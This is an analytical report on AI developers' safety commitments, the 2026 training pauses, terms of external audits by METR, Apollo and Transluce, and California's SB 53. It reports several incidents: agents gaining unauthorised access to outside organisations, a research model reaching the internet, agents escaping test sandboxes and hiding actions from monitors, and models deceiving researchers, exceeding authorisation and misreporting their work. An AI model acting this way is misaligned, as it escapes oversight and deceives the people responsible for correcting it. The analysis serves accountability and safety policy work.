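
Anthropic did retain a pledge to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

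In the first situation Anthropic has no close rival, and in the second all its rivals are careful. The pledge doesn't cover the case where a careless rival is close behind. A delay would hurt Anthropic most in that case, which is also the one it gave as its reason for changing the policy. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have the information to tell which situation it is in. Even Karnofsky thought these clauses would do little good or harm. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause at any time, and the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. An assessor could quote that line in an argument, but Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking its word.

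Other developers' frameworks had already made commitments depend partly on what competitors did. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which the company has been rewriting, let it relax its requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind described its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did.

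These clauses address the same competitive pressure that Anthropic describes, but they give a developer a new way to answer an adverse finding. Suppose an assessor reports that a safeguard stops only 90% of attacks when the developer had promised 99%. Without a competitor clause, the developer has to fix the safeguard or break its promise. The clause may let it reply instead that a rival's equivalent stops only 80%. A third company can then point to the 90% to justify lowering its own standard. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down, especially the public announcement, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met most of them.

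Anthropic has a clause that works in the opposite direction. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, though it will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

### Did anyone pay for a broken or abandoned promise?

There is no visible sign that customers punished Anthropic for the policy change. Its reported revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to over $30 billion in April, so any boycott was probably small. But these figures can't isolate the effect of the change, because demand for Anthropic's models was already rising and might have risen slightly faster if the company had kept the pledge. Many of the new customers had probably never heard of the pledge.

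Google and OpenAI were criticised over the missing documents of 2025, but neither is known to have been fined. The White House commitments carried no penalties and set up nobody to monitor them. To correct this flaw, Wang and colleagues wanted companies to report after six months on what they had done, and hoped the reports would also show whether the promises had changed a company's behaviour. Anthropic amended its policy through its own procedure and published its reasons, so there was no breach to punish. Observers could object only to the merits of the new policy or to the fact that the company had changed it.

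This is evidence against the theory that customers will enforce safety promises. Revenue doesn't measure the internal difficulty of the change, though, and Karnofsky's account suggests that it was substantial. Staff argued about whether the new goals would work as well as the old threat, and he wished afterwards that the change had been easier to make.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic paused some of its training six months after it dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI paused some of its training twice and cancelled a major release. The table lists these decisions with two others from the same year.

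| Month | What the developer held back | What prompted it | Did the developer cite its framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic cancelled the release of Mythos | Its judgement that the model was too good at finding software flaws | Not known |
| August | OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that lacked stricter controls | Its own capability tests | Yes, the "critical" threshold |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in | Not known |
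| August | Anthropic paused higher-risk training for several weeks | Break-ins by its own agents during tests | Not known |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | A research model that reached the internet | Not in its reported statements |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own tests before release | It cited its standard for releases |

No independent finding is known to have prompted any of these pauses. Anthropic paused after it discovered that its agents had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. It then asked METR to review the incidents, as Fortune (2026) reported. Because the pause came before the review, the review could only have influenced what Anthropic did afterwards.

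Some people in the industry credited the pauses to a different promise. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for government help in building a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many people believe to work at OpenAI, wondered on X whether the pauses were a success for the letter, and joked that next time the companies should act before losing control of anything. The main difficulty with crediting the letter is that it didn't commit either company to pause and, as his joke implied, both had just had incidents that would have worried even a developer that had signed nothing. The letter may still have made it more awkward for them to carry on as before.

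OpenAI's September pause is the best-documented case. A research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and also stopped using them internally, so its staff lost their best tools. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its networks and resumed training on October 1. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a fairly narrow assurance.

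OpenAI didn't announce the restart until October 23. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had published their findings on OpenAI's monitoring the day before. The findings included an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They came from a pilot review earlier in the year, so OpenAI may have known of them while training was stopped. But nobody outside the company is known to have approved the decision to resume.

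The cancelled release looks more like a promise kept at a sacrifice. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In OpenAI's internal tests, the new model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* also quotes her, in Portuguese, as saying that OpenAI applies an extremely high standard of safety when it releases a model to users.

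Jain was describing a standard for behaviour, and she doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework in her reported remarks. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports its work. Waiting was also easier because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other new models that month, so customers still had something new to buy.

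At about the same time, the UK AI Security Institute published an adverse finding on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. The Blaze reports that in a simulated, offline environment, the model developed and tested an attack 38.8% of the time, more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI is not known to have withdrawn Astra. A simulation is weaker evidence than real harm, and OpenAI may have had safeguards that the test did not reflect. Still, OpenAI held back an unreleased model because of its own tests, but apparently kept selling Astra after an outsider reported similar behaviour. Withdrawing Astra would have cost far more because customers depended on it.

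These decisions show that developers will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety without having specifically promised to. The sacrifices were modest, however. OpenAI lost 11 days of training in September, whereas Karnofsky thought the old Anthropic pledge might require a pause of years. Anthropic released a version of Mythos in June under tighter restrictions, two months after cancelling the original. No safety promise, let alone an assessor's finding, has yet led a developer to accept a delay long enough for a competitor to overtake it.

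### The threshold Anthropic crossed in November

Anthropic's old pledge would soon have faced that test. In 2025 the company set a threshold for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross it, or the upper threshold for weapons, within two years. Less than nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced that it had met a very similar threshold in its 2026 policy.

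If the pledge had still been in force, Anthropic would probably have had to begin a pause of unknown length, say publicly that it was making an exception, or find a reason to conclude that it hadn't crossed the threshold. Karnofsky had predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest about its models once being honest no longer meant having to stop. The announcement fits his prediction, though hiding such a fact from investors in a stock market filing would have been risky anyway.

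Moving towards METR's view of Anthropic's models could have delayed the company's development by years under the old pledge, but required very little sacrifice under the new policy. Dropping the promise may well have made Anthropic more willing to agree with its assessor, but less likely to make large sacrifices in response.

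## Who controls what auditors can see and publish?

The public could see Anthropic move towards METR's view in November because METR was free to publish its disagreement. If METR had reached the same conclusion under a non-disclosure agreement like the one that covered its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, Anthropic could have kept its old position, and few outsiders would have known that there was a finding to respond to.

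Customers, investors and regulators can't react to a finding they have never heard of. In the earlier model of a developer's decision, *q* was the chance that the public learns the developer ignored a finding. This requires the finding to become public and outsiders to then discover that the developer did nothing about it. If each step has a 0.5 chance, *q* is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With the invented numbers used earlier, that is slightly too low for a promise to matter, because the developer would ignore the finding with or without one. If assessors could publish nine findings in ten, *q* would rise to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and a developer that had made a promise would comply. But if outsiders discover that a developer ignored a published finding only one time in ten, *q* can't exceed 0.1, however freely assessors publish.

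A developer influences both chances through the terms on which it gives assessors access. It can also prevent an adverse finding by limiting which questions assessors examine or which models, documents and employees they see.

### Approval before publication

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with the organisations that test its models before release. An assessor may use its results in research or academic publications if the use is not commercial and reveals no confidential information. It must also submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing or disclosing anything.

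OpenAI describes this review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The published excerpts don't limit the review to those grounds, so OpenAI could apparently also withhold approval because a finding was embarrassing. Nothing suggests that it has done so, but outsiders probably wouldn't hear about it if it had.

OpenAI's terms define confidential information very broadly. The definition includes the assessor's own work and even the terms of the contract, so an assessor whose text OpenAI rejected might not be free to explain why it had published nothing. It also includes results from any model, or snapshot of a model, that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. Apollo's advice against deploying Claude Opus 4 concerned an early snapshot, which Anthropic replaced with a later version before release. Under OpenAI's terms, a result like that would stay confidential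 even after the finished model was released, unless OpenAI gave written permission to publish it.

One of the excerpts is less strict. It lets noncommercial researchers publish results from the public version of a model, and it ends the duty of confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets. By then the developer will usually have replaced the model, so the finding would be of little use to customers. The assessor may also disclose information if a law or court order requires it, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

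METR was still working under similar terms in June 2026, when it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its note on the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had shared sensitive information (METR, 2026). Lawyers can check a text for trade secrets, but it is less clear why communications staff, who look after the company's reputation, should have a say in what an independent assessor publishes.

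There is a reasonable case for letting developers review audit reports before publication. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and it might have shared less if METR had been free to publish anything. But a developer can protect its secrets by removing particular passages, without having the power to block the whole report.

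### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could release. But no company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

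Until a company had approved the release of any of its information, it could still leave the project without METR telling anyone. A company could apparently read an unfavourable private report and then withdraw. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any company started the project besides the four that finished it.

Companies could also remove or anonymise their non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Readers therefore depend on METR's judgement about what mattered, though METR had seen the full evidence and had no fee at stake.

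METR imposed some of the restraint itself. It needs good relations with these companies, and it admits that this influenced the project's design and smaller decisions. It contested relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, which a careful assessor might do anyway. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is a bigger loss to the public because customers can't avoid the company with the weakest safeguards if they don't know which of the four it is.

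### Two reviews at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

OpenAI limited the investigation of the Hugging Face attack mainly through its scope, which covered only the week of July 7 to 13 and excluded OpenAI's planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues therefore did not cover the message-board activity that an OpenAI team had noticed in late May, which the public learned about from OpenAI itself. Transcripts from that week in July show clearly what the agents did, but they are poor evidence of whether people at OpenAI could have stopped them sooner.

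METR and Redwood Research also reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring between July 21 and August 11. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and lent them devices that stayed in the building. According to Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026), OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. The summary came out 72 days after the review ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the assessors were not free to disclose those redactions independently. The assessors expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

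AI companies worry that evaluators working inside the company could take proprietary information to rivals. Publishing the details of a flaw in a monitoring system would also help anyone who wanted to exploit it. OpenAI therefore had good reasons to keep parts of the 61 pages private, but those reasons don't apply to the number of faults, their severity and how many OpenAI had fixed. Those facts are most of what outsiders need to judge its response.

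### OpenAI's embedded assessments

The arrangements OpenAI announced on November 16 let assessors publish much more. OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The table combines the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* with those in Apollo's and OpenAI's announcements, which thezvi quotes at length.

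| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests and monitors missed | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training |
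| Duration | Four months | Not announced | Six weeks from early December, with a follow-on of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 | Not announced |
| Access | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and approved staff | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents | Model internals, studied on Goodfire's own platform |
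| Publication right | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, which Apollo may explain | May publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Editorial control, subject to redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Will publish findings as work progresses, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| Dispute procedure | No appeal announced; may report a refused attestation | Not announced | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee, which Transluce may also approach directly | Not announced |

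METR examines a reinforcement learning run, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR may set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI concedes that this scope is narrower than METR's own proposal for assessing alignment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing a developer's internal incidents and examining whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. OpenAI and METR have only preliminarily agreed on a further review of OpenAI's monitoring.

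Apollo has the most detailed protection against a developer that dislikes a result. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This rule would be hard to enforce on its own because nearly all unfavourable evidence from inside a company is also confidential, so OpenAI can cite confidentiality whatever its real reason. Apollo's better protection is its right to tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge those conclusions.

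Information from employees is harder to publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless it confirms it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but probably not that the monitor had been off for a week.

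OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Assessors especially need to hear from employees whose managers have dismissed a problem, but those employees have good reason to stay away because OpenAI would know they had approached Apollo.

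One feature of Apollo's assessment should make an adverse finding harder to bury. The assessment tests four claims that OpenAI has already made public:

- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it

Apollo has to report its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. If its reports passed over one of the claims, readers would notice.

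Transluce also published its terms in advance, and will report which of its requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined. The main restriction is that Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that reached the internet in September was a research model, and Transluce could not have published findings on a model like that before its release. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full, unredacted findings. The committee's copy could matter more than the public one, because directors can ask executives what they did about a fault even if customers never learn of it.

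thezvi points out that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He says Goodfire's work seems closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. Any of the four might come across evidence of a broken commitment, but compliance reviewers would have to look for it.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public less than three weeks after the announcement. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the entire scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give, and that trying to influence decisions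 during talks was disappointing. Chen said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

Neither man identified a particular request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The four published claims do help show why the dispute matters. Records from one training run may show whether training rewarded deception, but Apollo would also need records of internal use to establish that no model tried to subvert controls while OpenAI's staff were using it for other work.

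Nightingale, an AI safety research group, predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. An inconclusive result would damage OpenAI less than an adverse finding, because Apollo would not have shown that any model or safeguard was deficient, and OpenAI would have no identified fault to fix or ignore. A developer can therefore turn a possible adverse finding into an inconclusive one by restricting access, without asking the auditor to redact anything.

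Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether monitors cover every internal use. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day and before the pilot began, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

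### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

On September 12 Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The November terms are narrower, and Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, complained that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. She thought interviews were important because employees can tell assessors what the assessors are missing. None of the four can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another.

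OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

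These are fair reasons for starting small, but OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised. According to thezvi, OpenAI's announcement did not mention his pledge. Anthropic has shown that wider access is possible by giving the METR team there roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. If OpenAI extends its programme in 2027, the pilots will look like a slow start on the pledge.

The pledge still lets critics say that Altman broke his word, rather than only that the November terms were narrower than they would like. Journalists have repeated the comparison between the pledge and the terms, but this public criticism has evidently not been enough to change the terms so far. The pledge may also have helped bring about the programme, although government pressure and the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI other reasons to begin one.

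### The dismissal of three researchers

Before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. It accused them of sharing confidential information with METR, which they deny. NPR reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Afterwards, the three said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary given Altman's promise.

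The three have a grievance against OpenAI, so their view of its motives warrants some caution. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified. A company that gives assessors sensitive material needs enforceable rules about who may share what.

Even a justified dismissal can make other employees more cautious. An engineer who is unsure whether a document is confidential now has a strong reason not to show it to an assessor, particularly since OpenAI decides what counts as confidential. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling staff in writing what information they may give assessors without asking first, and by promising not to punish honest mistakes. Without such protection, the employees who know most about ignored findings will be reluctant to talk to assessors.

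### Who pays the assessor?

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and promises that payment never depends on the results. This rules out paying for favorable findings, but an assessor who wants to be hired again may still prefer not to annoy OpenAI. METR and Transluce avoid this problem by refusing payment. OpenAI does cover Transluce's computing costs and lend it devices and workspace, but Transluce couldn't keep any of this as profit.

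OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is normal for people who will handle secrets. It would be a problem if OpenAI used it to exclude a researcher who had criticised the company, which Transluce's terms don't specifically forbid.

Anthropic's choice of Faculty as its first embedded evaluator created a larger conflict of interest, because Anthropic pays Faculty's owner, Accenture, for the work and also does other business with it. Evaluators raised concerns about such conflicts in an open letter. The other business is probably more worrying than the fee. For illustration, suppose a firm earns $2 million from an assessment and $50 million from other work connected with the same developer. Even if it did the assessment for free, it would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the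 developer to protect the $50 million.

Anthropic's policy has a conflict-of-interest rule for people who review Risk Reports, but the rule does not clearly apply to embedded evaluators. A firm as large as Accenture would easily meet the condition that its income should not depend entirely on AI developers. It would violate the ban on financial interests if a commercial partnership counts as one.

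An unpaid assessor isn't fully independent either, as METR's admissions about the Frontier Risk Report show. But METR disclosed its compromises in detail, and it has published findings that Anthropic had reason to dislike. A consulting firm might be equally candid, though its other contracts would give it less reason to be. Experiments on auditors' pay in other industries provide better evidence than any yet available from AI.

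### AI Assurance Levels

Because audit arrangements vary so much, a developer can truthfully announce an "independent assessment" that proves very little. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, to make these differences visible. The grades run from level 1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to level 4, continuous verification. Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so level 2 is the most a developer could realistically arrange now.

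By this standard, Apollo's pilot probably belongs at level 1. It lasts four months and covers agreed claims about particular models. OpenAI selects the employees, and if it wanted to hide something, it could keep Apollo away from the relevant model or person. Nothing suggests that it is doing this, but Apollo's conclusions can't be much more reliable than the material OpenAI provides.

If each audit were labelled with its level, customers and journalists could ask why a developer had settled for level 1 when level 2 was available. But a high level would not by itself reveal that a developer had ignored a finding. An auditor could examine a company continuously, catch every deception and report only to the board, in which case the public would have good reason to trust the audit but would not know what it had found.

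### Would the public learn that a developer ignored a finding?

The answer depends on whether the assessor can publish the finding and also see what the developer does next.

| Arrangement | Can the assessor publish an unfavourable finding? | Could the public learn that the developer ignored it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts of 2025 | Only with OpenAI's written approval | Very unlikely |
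| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Yes, with evidence the company agrees to release, unless the company has already left | Possibly, if the company joins a later round |
| Hugging Face investigation | Yes, on the week it covered | No, because repairs were out of scope |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring | In a broad summary | Only in part; the assessors could say they had not verified the fixes |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Yes, with redactions it may explain | Only if OpenAI's response falls within the pilot and its agreed scope |
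| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes, for released models | Possibly, in the follow-on planned for 2027 |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Probably, while METR keeps its access |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the most likely to expose an ignored finding, because METR has a good chance of noticing if the company hasn't acted and is free to say so. METR's access is voluntary, and Anthropic could presumably end it. But abruptly ending a well-known arrangement would attract attention, while a silent exit from the Frontier Risk Report might not.

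At OpenAI, Transluce's planned second assessment looks the most promising. OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how test results inform its release decisions, so Transluce might learn that executives had seen an unfavourable result and released a model anyway. The two organisations have not settled the details, so it is too early to know whether Transluce could publish such a finding.

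Most of the other arrangements end when the assessor delivers a report, so a developer that intends to ignore the findings only has to wait. This would be fairly easy to change with a contract that let the assessor return after 90 days and publish how many of its recommendations the developer had adopted, rejected or left unanswered, with a rating of how serious each one was. A developer might object to the embarrassment, but it could hardly claim that these counts were trade secrets. METR published a similar tally for gpt-oss, and it revealed no secrets that would have helped a rival or an attacker. The assessor could withhold the technical details of any remaining faults until the developer had fixed them.

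## When can a regulator or court enforce the promise?

A voluntary promise can acquire legal force if it misleads customers or investors, if the developer repeats it in an agreement with a regulator, or if a statute requires the developer to keep it. A safety framework is not a contract with the public, so people who read one on a company's website normally can't sue when the company departs from it. An assessor that returns after 90 days and finds its recommendations unanswered can embarrass the developer, but it can't fine the developer or order it to act. A court can do both if ignoring the recommendations broke the law, but ignoring them is usually legal.

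### Misleading customers and investors

American consumer-protection law forbids businesses to mislead customers about things that matter to them. The Federal Trade Commission has long used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including policies they had no legal duty to write. Officials could treat a safety framework the same way. If a developer announced that outside experts test every model before release, and then released one without such testing, officials would have to show that the statement was misleading and important to customers, but not that the model was dangerous.

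This law applies less well when a developer ignores an audit finding. Suppose an assessor reports that a safeguard fails one time in five. Leaving the safeguard as it is deceives nobody unless the developer had promised to repair such faults, and few frameworks include that promise. If the developer keeps telling customers that the safeguard is reliable, the assessor's report becomes evidence that it knew otherwise. But the developer could then comply with the law by toning down its advertising, without fixing the fault.

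Under securities law, American investors in a company's first public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This could matter for Anthropic, which is preparing to list its shares. Vague assurances carry fairly little legal risk, however. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna because its general statements about integrity and compliance were too broad for investors to rely on. Anthropic would face much more legal risk if it falsely claimed that an outside organisation had confirmed its compliance with its policy.

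Companies can also protect themselves by warning investors. Anthropic acknowledged in its November filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Shareholders would then find it hard to argue that Anthropic had hidden the danger, though the warning doesn't reduce the danger itself.

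California gained more direct power over OpenAI in 2025, when the company wanted clearance to restructure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware told its board that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this, as MLex (2025) reported. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later signed a binding agreement with the company. The agreement required security commitments, including a committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report. This is presumably the committee that will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. But the state had this leverage only because OpenAI, unlike Google and Meta, began as a charity.

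### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes a developer's own framework enforceable. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

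A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

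The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, such as setting capability thresholds, securing model weights and using third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The law doesn't specify how often third parties must make these assessments, what access they need or what happens if they object. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that clause. A developer could therefore write that it consults outsiders "where appropriate", and it would be hard to show that it had broken its promise.

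Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It could satisfy the last requirement by reporting that two organisations tested the model for three weeks. If one of them carried out an assessment under the framework, the developer would presumably have to summarise the result too. It wouldn't have to publish the assessor's recommendations or explain why it rejected them.

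A developer does not have to publish a report on models it uses only internally. Instead, it sends summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and these are exempt from public records requests. The office could therefore learn of a danger that customers never hear about, but the law does not explicitly give it the power to order a repair.

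The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. It excuses a false statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. It does not excuse breaking the framework itself, so a developer that honestly misread its own rules could still be liable.

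A large developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic's revenue run rate passed $30 billion in April, which is about $1 million every 18 minutes. The direct legal penalty *L* in the earlier model of a developer's decision is therefore tiny compared with the cost of a long delay, unless a court finds many violations. A lawsuit might still change the decision by making public a finding that the developer ignored.

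SB 53 makes it risky for a developer to depart from a promise secretly, but the developer can weaken the promise by changing its framework. It doesn't need anyone's permission, though it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

### Which employees can report an ignored finding?

SB 53 gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

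This protection covers an employee's reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or a colleague with the authority to investigate, but not to outside assessors. An engineer who tells METR that managers have ignored its advice can't rely on this protection, though she could safely tell the attorney general if she had good reason to think they had broken the company's framework. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers over alleged disclosures to METR shows why the omission matters.

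Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. An ignored finding could reach the board this way. But if the framework never required managers to act on the finding, an employee who complained would need to show that the danger was serious enough to qualify by itself.

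### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that this was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special protections to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI didn't appear to have applied them before release.

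OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if a model with high hacking ability could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the report released with the model. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no sign of this autonomy. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public tests of autonomous work.

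A lawyer at Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and thought the rule was clear. A judge would not have to accept the developer's interpretation, unlike an assessor working under Anthropic's policy. An auditor with access to internal records could have found out whether OpenAI's staff had read the rule that way before the launch. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and it is not known to have brought a case over the release.

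### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, the day the company announced its embedded assessments. The suit followed the Hugging Face break-in, a formal investigation and a subpoena. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In the opening paragraphs, Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave misleading assurances about monitoring its models and testing them in secure environments, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

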